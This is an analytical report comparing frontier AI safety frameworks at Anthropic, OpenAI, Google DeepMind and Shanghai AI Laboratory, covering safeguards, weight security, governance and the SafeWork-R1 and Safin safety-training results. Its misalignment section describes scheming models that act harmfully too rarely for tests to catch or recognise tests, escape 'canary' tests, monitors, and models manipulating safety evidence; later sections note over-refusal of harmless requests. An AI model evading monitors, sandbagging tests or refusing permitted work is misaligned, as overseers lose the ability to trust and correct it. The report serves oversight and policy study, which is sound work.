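Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold has still had some effect at Anthropic. In February 2026, while the old threshold was in force, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Publishing a report is much less of a burden than delaying a release, so this is limited evidence of how the company would treat doubt when more was at stake.

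Shanghai AI Laboratory was unsure about the biological and chemical risks, and responded only by calling for more detailed study. It had not built the models and had no control over how their developers released them.

A developer of open-weight models has more reason to be cautious when test results are uncertain, because it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues want such developers to set more cautious triggers in their pre-release tests. If OpenAI discovered that it had underestimated Astra's abilities in biology, it could restrict access the same day, while an open-weight developer could only warn people about the copies they already had.

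## What safeguards each framework requires

The frameworks require different safeguards at different steps. OpenAI and Google DeepMind require early protection of model weights, because a thief could copy them before release. Limits on misuse usually come later, when outsiders are about to get access to the model.

| Framework and level | To continue development | For internal use | For public release |
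|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Weight security | Nothing further | Misuse safeguards |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Weight security | Misalignment safeguards, if the use is large-scale | Misuse safeguards |
| OpenAI, High in AI self-improvement | Weight security | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| OpenAI, Critical in any area | Safeguards and security at a Critical standard, which version 2 doesn't define | The same | The same |
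| Google DeepMind, misuse CCLs | Weight security | Nothing further | Misuse safeguards and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, AI research CCLs | Weight security | A safety case before high-risk uses | A safety case |
| Shanghai, yellow zone | Nothing specified | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | The same |
| Shanghai, red zone | Possible suspension | Possible suspension | Possible suspension |

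OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm to be in place before the release of a model rated High and during the development of one rated Critical. But version 2 does not specify the standard for Critical, and it calls for a halt to development until OpenAI does. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra broadly two days after rating it Critical, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The published framework has no standard by which outsiders can judge those protections.

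Anthropic isn't in the table because its current policy doesn't tie most safeguards to a particular step.

### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

For each capability threshold in version 3.4, Anthropic gives both its own plan and a recommendation for the industry. The recommendation describes what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

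| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same kind of argument, covering well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
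| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on monitoring | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Ambitious security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments and better internal attack testing | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

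Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation in the first and third rows, though it can't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says that it alone can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

The plan for automated research mostly lists work to do, while the recommendation describes a level of protection to reach. For example, Anthropic promises to fund and complete "moonshot" research into defending its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it could do this and still have model weights that a state could steal.

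Some of the plan comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and to avoid weakening goals simply because it has missed them. It makes a firmer promise to keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or report any noteworthy change.

The timing is also loose for internal models. If Anthropic finds that a model its staff already use poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish a new analysis. Staff can therefore use the model before the public sees any account of its risks.

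### Limits on misuse

The ASL-3 protections combine several defences against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. The main one is a set of classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic calls the original versions Constitutional Classifiers because it trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic promises that any replacements will be at least as robust.

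Anthropic's classifiers also block some legitimate science, so the company can exempt trusted users. It looks for weaknesses by having testers attack the system, paying outsiders who report jailbreaks, and gathering intelligence about real attackers.

OpenAI asks its staff to identify every plausible way in which someone could use a model to cause severe harm, and to block each one. They can do so by establishing one or more of three claims:

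- *Robustness.* Users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- *Usage monitoring.* People or automated systems catch misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable.
- *Trust-based access.* The people who can use the model won't use it for severe harm.

These defences work better together. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get weapons advice, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If monitoring leads to a ban after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Without bans, the filter would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to get the same result. But an attacker who can open ten accounts can still make 100 attempts, which is why OpenAI's examples include identity checks to keep banned users from returning.

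Google DeepMind lists similar possible safeguards, including safety training, monitoring, user verification and action against accounts. Google then judges the risk that remains after these measures. A small private release needs less protection than a public one, and evidence that few people attempt a particular kind of misuse can justify weaker safeguards. If the model has reached a CCL, Google adds a safety case and can release the model only after the company's reviewers accept the risk.

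Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, added protections against misuse, and introduced monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity. But OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

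OpenAI also said that, based on later tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, the company already had adequate protection but was not using it on the model it was testing. Requirements that begin at release do not cover models at that stage.

### Protection of the model weights

RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights in a 2024 report. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should usually be able to stop.

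| RAND level | Attackers the developer should usually stop | Where the companies recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Google DeepMind's "Level 2+" builds on this for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google DeepMind, for AI that accelerates AI research |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations | Google DeepMind, for fully automated AI research; Anthropic, for novel weapons and automated research |
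| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations | None of the three companies |

Google introduced Level 2+ in April 2026. It starts from RAND's Level 2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These might include background checks, a dedicated insider-threat team, a search of the training data for signs of tampering, and security staff on call day and night.

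Google gives a different reason for stopping at this level in each area. For biological weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help have few resources, so they are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. For hacking, it recognises that states might well want a capable model, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage from a theft and thinks higher security would slow innovation too much. The second argument is weaker because it depends on everyone else defending themselves in time if a capable state gets the model.

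At Level 3, Google might prevent anyone from accessing the model weights on their own. At Level 4, it might also isolate the weights and strengthen the security of its data centres. Google recommends these levels to all developers and says they will do little good unless others adopt them too. It can also decide that lower security is adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers use for similar models, even if their security is weak.

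Anthropic's ASL-3 security is aimed mainly at non-state attackers. When Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls. One required two people to authorise access to the model weights, and another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights of a large model take up so much space, this limit would make copying them slow and give the company a better chance of noticing a theft.

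For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with" RAND Level 4 but doesn't promise to reach it alone. Level 4 is one level below the standard that RAND called "currently not possible". If other developers or states joined a credible system for enforcing the industry-wide safety rules, Anthropic would no longer count them as threats to each other's model weights, and the recommended security could be lower for everyone.

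The recommendation for automated research also covers a company's own staff. A developer would have to show that a malicious employee with the greatest possible access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says the necessary controls should apply even to the chief executive. Google DeepMind, by contrast, thinks its normal background checks and access restrictions are enough to prevent employees from misusing models at its current misuse thresholds.

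OpenAI's High standard requires specific security practices, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and regular outside audits. OpenAI doesn't use the RAND levels, and its standard doesn't name the attackers that these practices should stop.

### Measures against misaligned behaviour

Filters on a public product do little if the danger comes from a model working inside the company, where it may have access to research systems. OpenAI describes five claims that could support the use of such a model:

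- The model can't carry out a severe harm by itself.
- It applies human values reliably in new situations.
- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect harmful actions and stop them.
- Restrictions on its access leave it unable to cause the harm.

As with misuse, one or more claims must cover each plausible route to severe harm. To test these claims, OpenAI suggests that a tester could play a hostile AI agent to see whether the monitors notice. It also suggests a "canary" test, in which the model tries to break out of a weaker copy of the company's controls. If the model fails, that is some evidence that the real controls will hold.

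*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, objects to relying on a model's good behaviour in tests, arguing that a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. If it did so once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and a model that recognised the test could avoid detection altogether. This is a good reason to prefer the claims about monitoring and restricted access, which could hold even if the model had harmful aims.

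Only the High threshold for cybersecurity clearly triggers these safeguards. Reaching High for AI self-improvement requires stronger weight security but does not clearly require these safeguards, even though the model would be doing much of the company's research. OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" when a model with dangerous abilities can also act for long periods without direction, but it is unclear whether the framework requires the report.

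Google DeepMind considers both the model's abilities and the danger of the work when deciding whether to require a safety case before internal use. For models at an AI research CCL, version 3.1 of its framework requires one before "high-risk" internal deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research or build the company's security systems.

The TCL for stealth and situational awareness has a lighter requirement. Google must periodically assess the risk from misalignment. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought during high-risk work. Google can also accept the risk if it decides the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, but this decision again raises the problem of judging a model by its behaviour in tests.

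Anthropic recommends that developers first show that their models are incapable of serious sabotage. As models improve and that argument weakens, developers would need other evidence, such as code review, restrictions on what models can access, and signs that the models don't deceive people. Once AI does most of the research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether a model has manipulated that evidence. Anthropic itself plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

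The Shanghai framework treats deception and self-replication like other risks. The zones determine the strength of the response, and the developer chooses the controls. The laboratory's 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, offers mitigation strategies for safer deployment, including for these two risks.

OpenAI has since described more exact controls outside its framework. In November 2026, the company said it trains models in an environment without internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds.

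### Lists, outcomes and arguments

The 35-second limit is easy to test with a stopwatch, but most of the duties in the frameworks are much harder to check because they take one of three forms.

| Form of duty | Example | What an outsider would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A list of controls | OpenAI's security practices for High models | Whether the company uses each control |
| An outcome | OpenAI's safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | How much risk remains, and how much is too much |
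| An argument | Google DeepMind's safety cases; Anthropic's recommendations to the industry | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

Anthropic at first listed specific safeguards, but in October 2024 it replaced many of the ASL-3 requirements with broader standards so that it could change its safeguards as it learned more. It now says that specifying controls for future models in advance is "overly rigid", and prefers to set out what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

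OpenAI's history supports the case for flexibility. It used to check its safeguards by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests on the protected model. If the model refused the questions, its score fell and the safeguards seemed to work. But the test didn't show what would happen when a determined user tried a jailbreak. OpenAI abandoned this method as flawed, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that the new approach to misuse is better. A company bound to the old test could have complied fully even if its model was still easy to jailbreak.

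Security experts have similar doubts about lists. Google follows RAND's security goals without adopting its detailed benchmarks, and quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, which makes it hard to know what should go on a permanent list.

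The objection to a flexible duty is that it may not constrain anyone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High standard for not stating how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. In the earlier example, the attacker's chance of success was 63% without bans and 10% with them. The words "sufficiently minimize" don't determine whether either figure is acceptable.

OpenAI's framework partly addresses this criticism by requiring staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. But the framework doesn't publish the required levels, so the criticism still holds for outsiders. Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones is better in this respect because it sets a fixed minimum. Outsiders could test it by running the same attacks on the old and new systems, if Anthropic gave them access to both.

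A company can state exactly what its safeguards must achieve and still let its engineers choose the methods. It could name the attackers it expects to stop and publish the results when skilled testers try to break in. The critique asks OpenAI for this kind of information. The RAND levels already specify which attackers to stop, but a promise to reach Level 3 means little if nobody outside the company can test it.

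Someone must also decide whether a safety argument is good enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge. OpenAI wants similar arguments for training runs but calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power.

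### Safeguards after the weights are public

Most of these measures depend on the developer controlling the computers on which the model runs. Many Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, release open-weight models, which others can run on their own computers. The developer cannot enforce classifiers, monitoring, identity checks or bans on those users, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless because they are already public.

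Safety training remains in a model's weights, but skilled users who have those weights can undo it. This is true even of SafeWork-R1, Shanghai AI Laboratory's attempt to build safety and capability together. Removing dangerous material from the training data may protect a model for longer, because an attacker must then supply the missing knowledge as well as undo the refusals. This is still only a partial defence against someone with good data and enough computing power.

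The loss of control also changes how much early misuse matters. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that customers reach through a company's servers, because small incidents will probably come before large ones and the company can withdraw the model when it notices them. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model once it has released the weights.

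The three companies treat the release of model weights differently. OpenAI says its tests should include further training of any model whose weights it plans to release, since attackers could do the same. Google DeepMind can waive its recommended weight security if it decides that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. It must still reduce the risk from an external release to an acceptable level, which would be difficult with safeguards that anyone could remove. Anthropic's policy has no provisions for publishing weights.

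The Shanghai framework's companion for open-weight models addresses the problem most directly. In it, Tse and colleagues use the framework's zones to decide whether a developer should publish the weights in full, in stages or not at all. The safeguards therefore have to be good enough before publication, whereas a company with a closed model can keep improving its filters after release.

*Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, proposes a similar system, in which developers would share more capable models under the right conditions and restrict access when there are credible threats of misuse. Releasing a model in stages lets a developer stop between them if testers find a problem. But each group that receives the weights can copy them, and a single leak would make a restricted release public.

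## SafeWork-R1, a model trained for safety and capability together

Most of the safeguards described so far surround a model, but Shanghai AI Laboratory has also tried to train safety into the model itself. Its best-known evidence that safety and capability can rise together is SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model that handles text and images. *SafeWork-R1*, published in July 2025, describes how the laboratory built the model from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using a training method called SafeLadder. Zhou Bowen, who introduced the AI-45° law, was the project's scientific director.

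SafeLadder relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The model tries answers to each question, and a verifier, which is a separate model or program, scores them. For a maths problem, a short program can compare the answer with the correct one. Safety is harder to score, so the researchers trained separate models to judge safety, values and knowledge.

### What the verifiers reward

The safety verifier accepts a refusal, an answer with a warning, or a plain answer to a harmless question. It marks down unsafe answers, illogical answers and unnecessary refusals, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. On the laboratory's own test set, it judged about 86% of answers correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1.

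The value verifier, trained on 80,000 examples of moral and social dilemmas, labels an answer "good" or "bad". If a request is malicious, a good answer must also steer the conversation towards something constructive.

The knowledge verifier rewards answers that are both correct and confident. It penalises correct answers given with low confidence, because rewarding lucky guesses would train the model to guess.

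### The four stages of SafeLadder

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of long reasoning, many of them from more capable models. This stage teaches the model to reason and has little to do with safety.

The next stage, M³-RL, uses reinforcement learning in two phases. The researchers first trained general ability alone, then safety, values and general ability together. They chose this order because models tended to forget their safety training when they went on to harder reasoning tasks. They also rewrote harmful questions in disguised forms so the model would learn to recognise jailbreaks.

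The third stage shortens the model's reasoning, which often contains harmful details even when the final answer is safe. For each general question, the researchers sort the model's answers by length and slightly favour the shorter half, though correctness still matters far more. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct long answer loses about 0.025 points. Each short answer gains 0.025 times the average score of the long ones, or 0.02 points if 80% of the long ones are correct.

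Finally, the model learns to search the web, read what it finds and state how confident it is. Training for accuracy alone can make a model overconfident, so the researchers set a reliability target of 0.9 and let the training program adjust the weight λ that it gives to reliability:

λ(next) = λ × exp(β(0.9 − measured reliability))

Here β controls the size of each adjustment. At a reliability of 0.7, the exponent is positive and the weight rises. At 0.95, the weight falls and accuracy counts for more.

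### Methods applied while the model answers

The researchers also developed two methods for correcting the model as it answers. In the automatic method, the model generates four possible continuations at each step, and three scoring models rate them for safety, values and knowledge. Another component weights the ratings according to the question. Suppose a question looks dangerous and the weights are 0.8 for safety, 0.1 for values and 0.1 for knowledge. A cautious continuation rated 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 would score 0.80, while a more informative one rated 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 would score 0.46.

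This raised the safety score on an internal test from 77.1 to 93.8, and factual accuracy from 49.2% to 54.3%. The researchers think safety improved more because good responses to harmful requests are alike, while good factual answers vary widely.

In the manual method, a user edits the model's reasoning, and a smaller model condenses the correction into a hint for the next attempt. When asked the same question again, SafeWork-R1 answered correctly more than 90% of the time after an edit, compared with about 60% after an ordinary conversation about the mistake.

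### The results

The researchers compared SafeWork-R1 with its base model and with several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both companies have since released much stronger models.

| Average score (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four safety benchmarks | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| Two value benchmarks | 49.9 | 64.9 | 53.0 | 52.2 |
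| Five reasoning benchmarks | 61.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 72.6 |

The laboratory's headline figure is an average relative gain of 46.54% on safety benchmarks. The average score on the four benchmarks rose by 25.8 percentage points. Much of the improvement came from one benchmark, SIUO, where a harmless picture and a harmless question can together lead to a dangerous answer. SafeWork-R1 scored 90.5% on it, compared with 38.2% for the base model.

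Training also made SafeWork-R1 less likely to give wrong answers confidently. When answering questions with web search, it was confidently wrong 8% of the time, compared with 43% for the base model and 46% for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 was more accurate overall.

The researchers report an average gain of 13.45% on seven general benchmarks, "without compromising general capabilities". But the score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. They say this is not a significant drop, although it is larger than the gains on four of the five reasoning benchmarks.

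The jailbreak results are also less certain than they look. The laboratory's own safety verifier rated SafeWork-R1's responses as harmless for 90% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, up from 61% for the base model. The verifier had also supplied rewards during training, so the model may partly have learned to give responses that the verifier rates as harmless. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had not rated as very harmful.

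The SafeWork-R1 paper also claims that safety and capability improved at a "45° balance rate" during training. Its headline gains in safety and capability give a much steeper angle of about 74 degrees (the arctangent of 46.54/13.45). Under a literal reading of the law, that is too much safety, which is another reason not to rely on the angle.

The laboratory applied the same method to three other models and got similar results. A version based on a DeepSeek reasoning model cut harmful responses on one benchmark from 62.0% to 0.2%. It lost about a point on each of two maths and science tests but gained 7 to 9 points on three others.

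### Whether safety training costs ability

Researchers use the term "safety tax" for a loss of ability caused by safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't fall.

SafeWork-R1's reasoning score rose by 7.7 points, but its safety training could still have lowered the score, because SafeLadder also trains reasoning directly. If the reasoning training alone would have added 10 points, then the safety training reduced the gain by 2.3. Measuring this effect would require a second model with the same reasoning training and no safety training.

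Other researchers have found in more direct tests that safety training makes models less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that compared two safety datasets for training a reasoning model. The dataset that made the model safer also reduced its ability more. The survey adds that methods for reducing this loss had still left a slight one.

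The size of the loss depends heavily on the training method. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two small reasoning models, and reinforcement learning left them safer and better at reasoning. *SafeGRPO* (2025) reports a similar result for models that handle images, and suggests that fine-tuning makes a model fit the safety examples too closely and forget other skills. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method blocked more than 98% of attacks on average across four models while preserving their abilities. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic alignment data during a model's initial training had only a marginal effect on ability.

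Training for capability can damage safety too. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on step-by-step reasoning can severely weaken a model's safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports this in three models that improved through their own training loop. Their reasoning got steadily better while their ability to refuse harmful requests collapsed. When the researchers held in place the part of each model that controlled refusals, less than 2% of the internal features they examined, safety stayed above 95% and the models gained as much capability as before.

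This supports both the laboratory's warning that safety falls behind by default and its belief that developers can prevent it.

### The laboratory's later models

Shanghai AI Laboratory has since moved from SafeLadder to changes in the model's architecture. *Safin-1* (2026) describes models with an added memory system, which raised average scores on ten capability benchmarks by about 2 points. The researchers then froze the main model and trained a separate "Safety State" within that memory. This cut the jailbreak success rate by 42% on the smaller model and 52% on the larger one. Because the Safety State is detachable, someone with the weights could easily remove it.

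*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a repeated cycle in which an automated system attacks a model, tries several ways of training it to resist the successful attacks, and keeps the version with the largest safety gain. That version must also follow instructions and answer harmless requests nearly as well as the original model. Comparing each version with the original stops small losses from adding up over many rounds.

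The laboratory combined these ideas in *Safin-1.5* (2026). The model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each piece of text. The researchers also moved knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks into extra experts, then deleted those experts from the public version. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%, the model's score fell from 83% to 44%. On the equivalent hacking test, it fell from 58% to 33%.

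The removal also held up much better under ordinary retraining than removal by a standard method, though the retraining was not a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. The researchers keep a full version for authorised users, and that version would need protection from theft.

*Safin-1.5* also gives a cleaner measure of the safety tax, because it reports scores from immediately before and after the attack-and-repair training. The table shows these scores for the original Safin-1 and the version without the hazardous experts.

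| Measure (%) | Safin-1, before and after | Version without hazardous experts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Success of an attack that hijacks the model's reasoning | 82.0 → 6.0 | 64.0 → 14.0 |
| Harmless requests answered in full | 88.4 → 85.6 | 95.2 → 86.8 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 → 84.3 | 92.6 → 87.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 77.1 → 79.4 | 79.2 → 76.8 |

The same kind of training had a small downside for one model and a noticeably larger one for the other, which the researchers call a "model-dependent tradeoff". The finished Safin-1.5 resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 5 and two leading Chinese models, but it fully answered only 86.8% of harmless requests, compared with at least 98.8% for each of the others.

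These results suggest that safety and ability do not trade off at a fixed rate. Developers can make a model much safer on benchmarks with little loss of ability, and better methods have reduced that loss. The evidence that they can avoid any loss is weaker.

### Testing the claim on more powerful models

SafeWork-R1's benchmarks mostly measure refusals, values and honesty, whereas a red line concerns the harm a model could make possible. The model gained 9 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes biology and chemistry. It may therefore have become more useful to a weapons maker who could get past its refusals, even as its safety scores rose. *Safin-1.5* measures hazardous knowledge, which is more relevant to red lines, but only with multiple-choice tests.

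The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens as models become vastly more capable. SafeLadder's 72-billion-parameter model averaged 89% on the four safety benchmarks and 69% on the five reasoning benchmarks, while the 7-billion-parameter version averaged about 84% and 52%. It is encouraging that the larger model was both safer and more capable, but both models are well below today's frontier.

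In a stronger experiment, researchers would train a series of models, each with ten times the effective compute of the one before, up to at least a thousandfold increase. To measure the safety tax, they would train two versions at each size, one with the safety method and one without it, and keep the capability training identical. Independent testers would then try to remove the refusals, measure what dangerous help the model could give, and look for sabotage in work that showed no sign of being a test.

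The laboratory's claim would be correct if the remaining risk stayed below the red lines at every model size and safety training didn't take a growing share of computing power. A steady refusal rate wouldn't be enough. If 10% of attacks succeeded at every size, but each success let an attacker do 100 times as much harm with the largest model as with the smallest, the expected harm per attack would be 100 times greater while the safety score stayed at 90%.

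## Who judges compliance at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At all three companies, executives or internal bodies decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The companies differ mainly in how much they disclose about who these decision-makers are and who can challenge them.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or assessment | Internal experts draft a Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards | The framework names nobody |
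| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Further approval | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | None in ordinary cases | None stated |
| Oversight | Board, Trust and at least 200 employees see the full report | A committee of the board | Internal reviews with "escalation procedures" |

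### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any plans that depend on it. They must promptly share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint board members.

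The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it, and must both approve the report only when marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose, plays a major role in the decision. If Anthropic found that a model could help terrorists make a weapon, but a rival's public model already gave the same help, it could argue that its own release would add little danger, even though the total danger was high. The two executives could not accept that argument unless the board and the Trust approved the report.

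A second check makes sense here, because the marginal risk argument gets easier to make as other developers become more careless. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether marginal risk played a "major" role.

Anthropic's employees also act as a check on its compliance. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. They can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company has to investigate every complaint and update the board each quarter, including on complaints it rejects. It also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to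 use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

### When Anthropic needs an outside review

Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that none of its models had crossed the threshold, so its policy did not require a review. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request one, and it must approve the reviewers.

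Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the two executives will normally have made their decision. Anthropic hopes to eventually finish the outside review before the board and the Trust see the report, which would give reviewers a better chance of changing the outcome.

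These reviewers judge substance, including the company's reasoning and the level of risk. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The check could reveal that the board never received a quarterly update, but not that a Risk Report reached the wrong conclusion. In their commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, Williams and Freund welcome the greater transparency but say the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

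### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. It recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by withholding its advice.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's decisions about compliance. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Anthropic's policy gives its board no comparable role in ordinary cases, although any board can overrule its chief executive. At both companies, directors depend heavily on what executives and staff tell them.

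OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties, under which the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for the European Union. OpenAI says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. Legal requirements have also led OpenAI to address manipulation and loss of control, for which its Preparedness Framework has no thresholds. The new framework's levels for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and it has none yet for manipulation.

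Google DeepMind publishes much less about its decisions. It lets "the appropriate governance function" decide whether to accept a model's remaining risk, but doesn't identify that function or explain who could object to its decision. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, named several bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 refers only to legal, compliance and safety reviews.

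Google assesses its own adherence to the framework at least once a year and sends the result to its corporate governance bodies. It also "aims" to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Outsiders can't tell who was responsible for a decision or whether anyone opposed it, though the internal process may be rigorous.

### Outside checks in late 2026

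Some outside checks examine whether a model is safe enough. Others ask only whether the company published a policy and followed it.

| Check | Does it judge whether a model is safe enough? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Yes, in published risk assessments | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | In part, on agreed questions about alignment and monitoring | No |
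| White House accord | No, outside auditors assess whether the company's controls work | No |
| Government testing institutes | In part, by measuring dangerous capabilities | No |
| California's SB 53 | No, it concerns publishing and following a framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it has a similar purpose | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, the European Commission can evaluate a model | Yes, in the EU |
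| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, if the government claims an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if a court agrees |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. They can therefore check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which is hard to do by testing a finished model.

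Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving this access. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It says evaluators need access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, as some of the information could help attackers and some is commercially sensitive.

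According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The arrangement's value depends partly on how Anthropic uses that power, since the most important evidence about a risk may also be the most sensitive.

METR has already publicly criticised Anthropic over the February Risk Report. Anthropic was free to disagree, and it still is when evaluators are embedded. The company says responsibility for the safety of its models remains its own.

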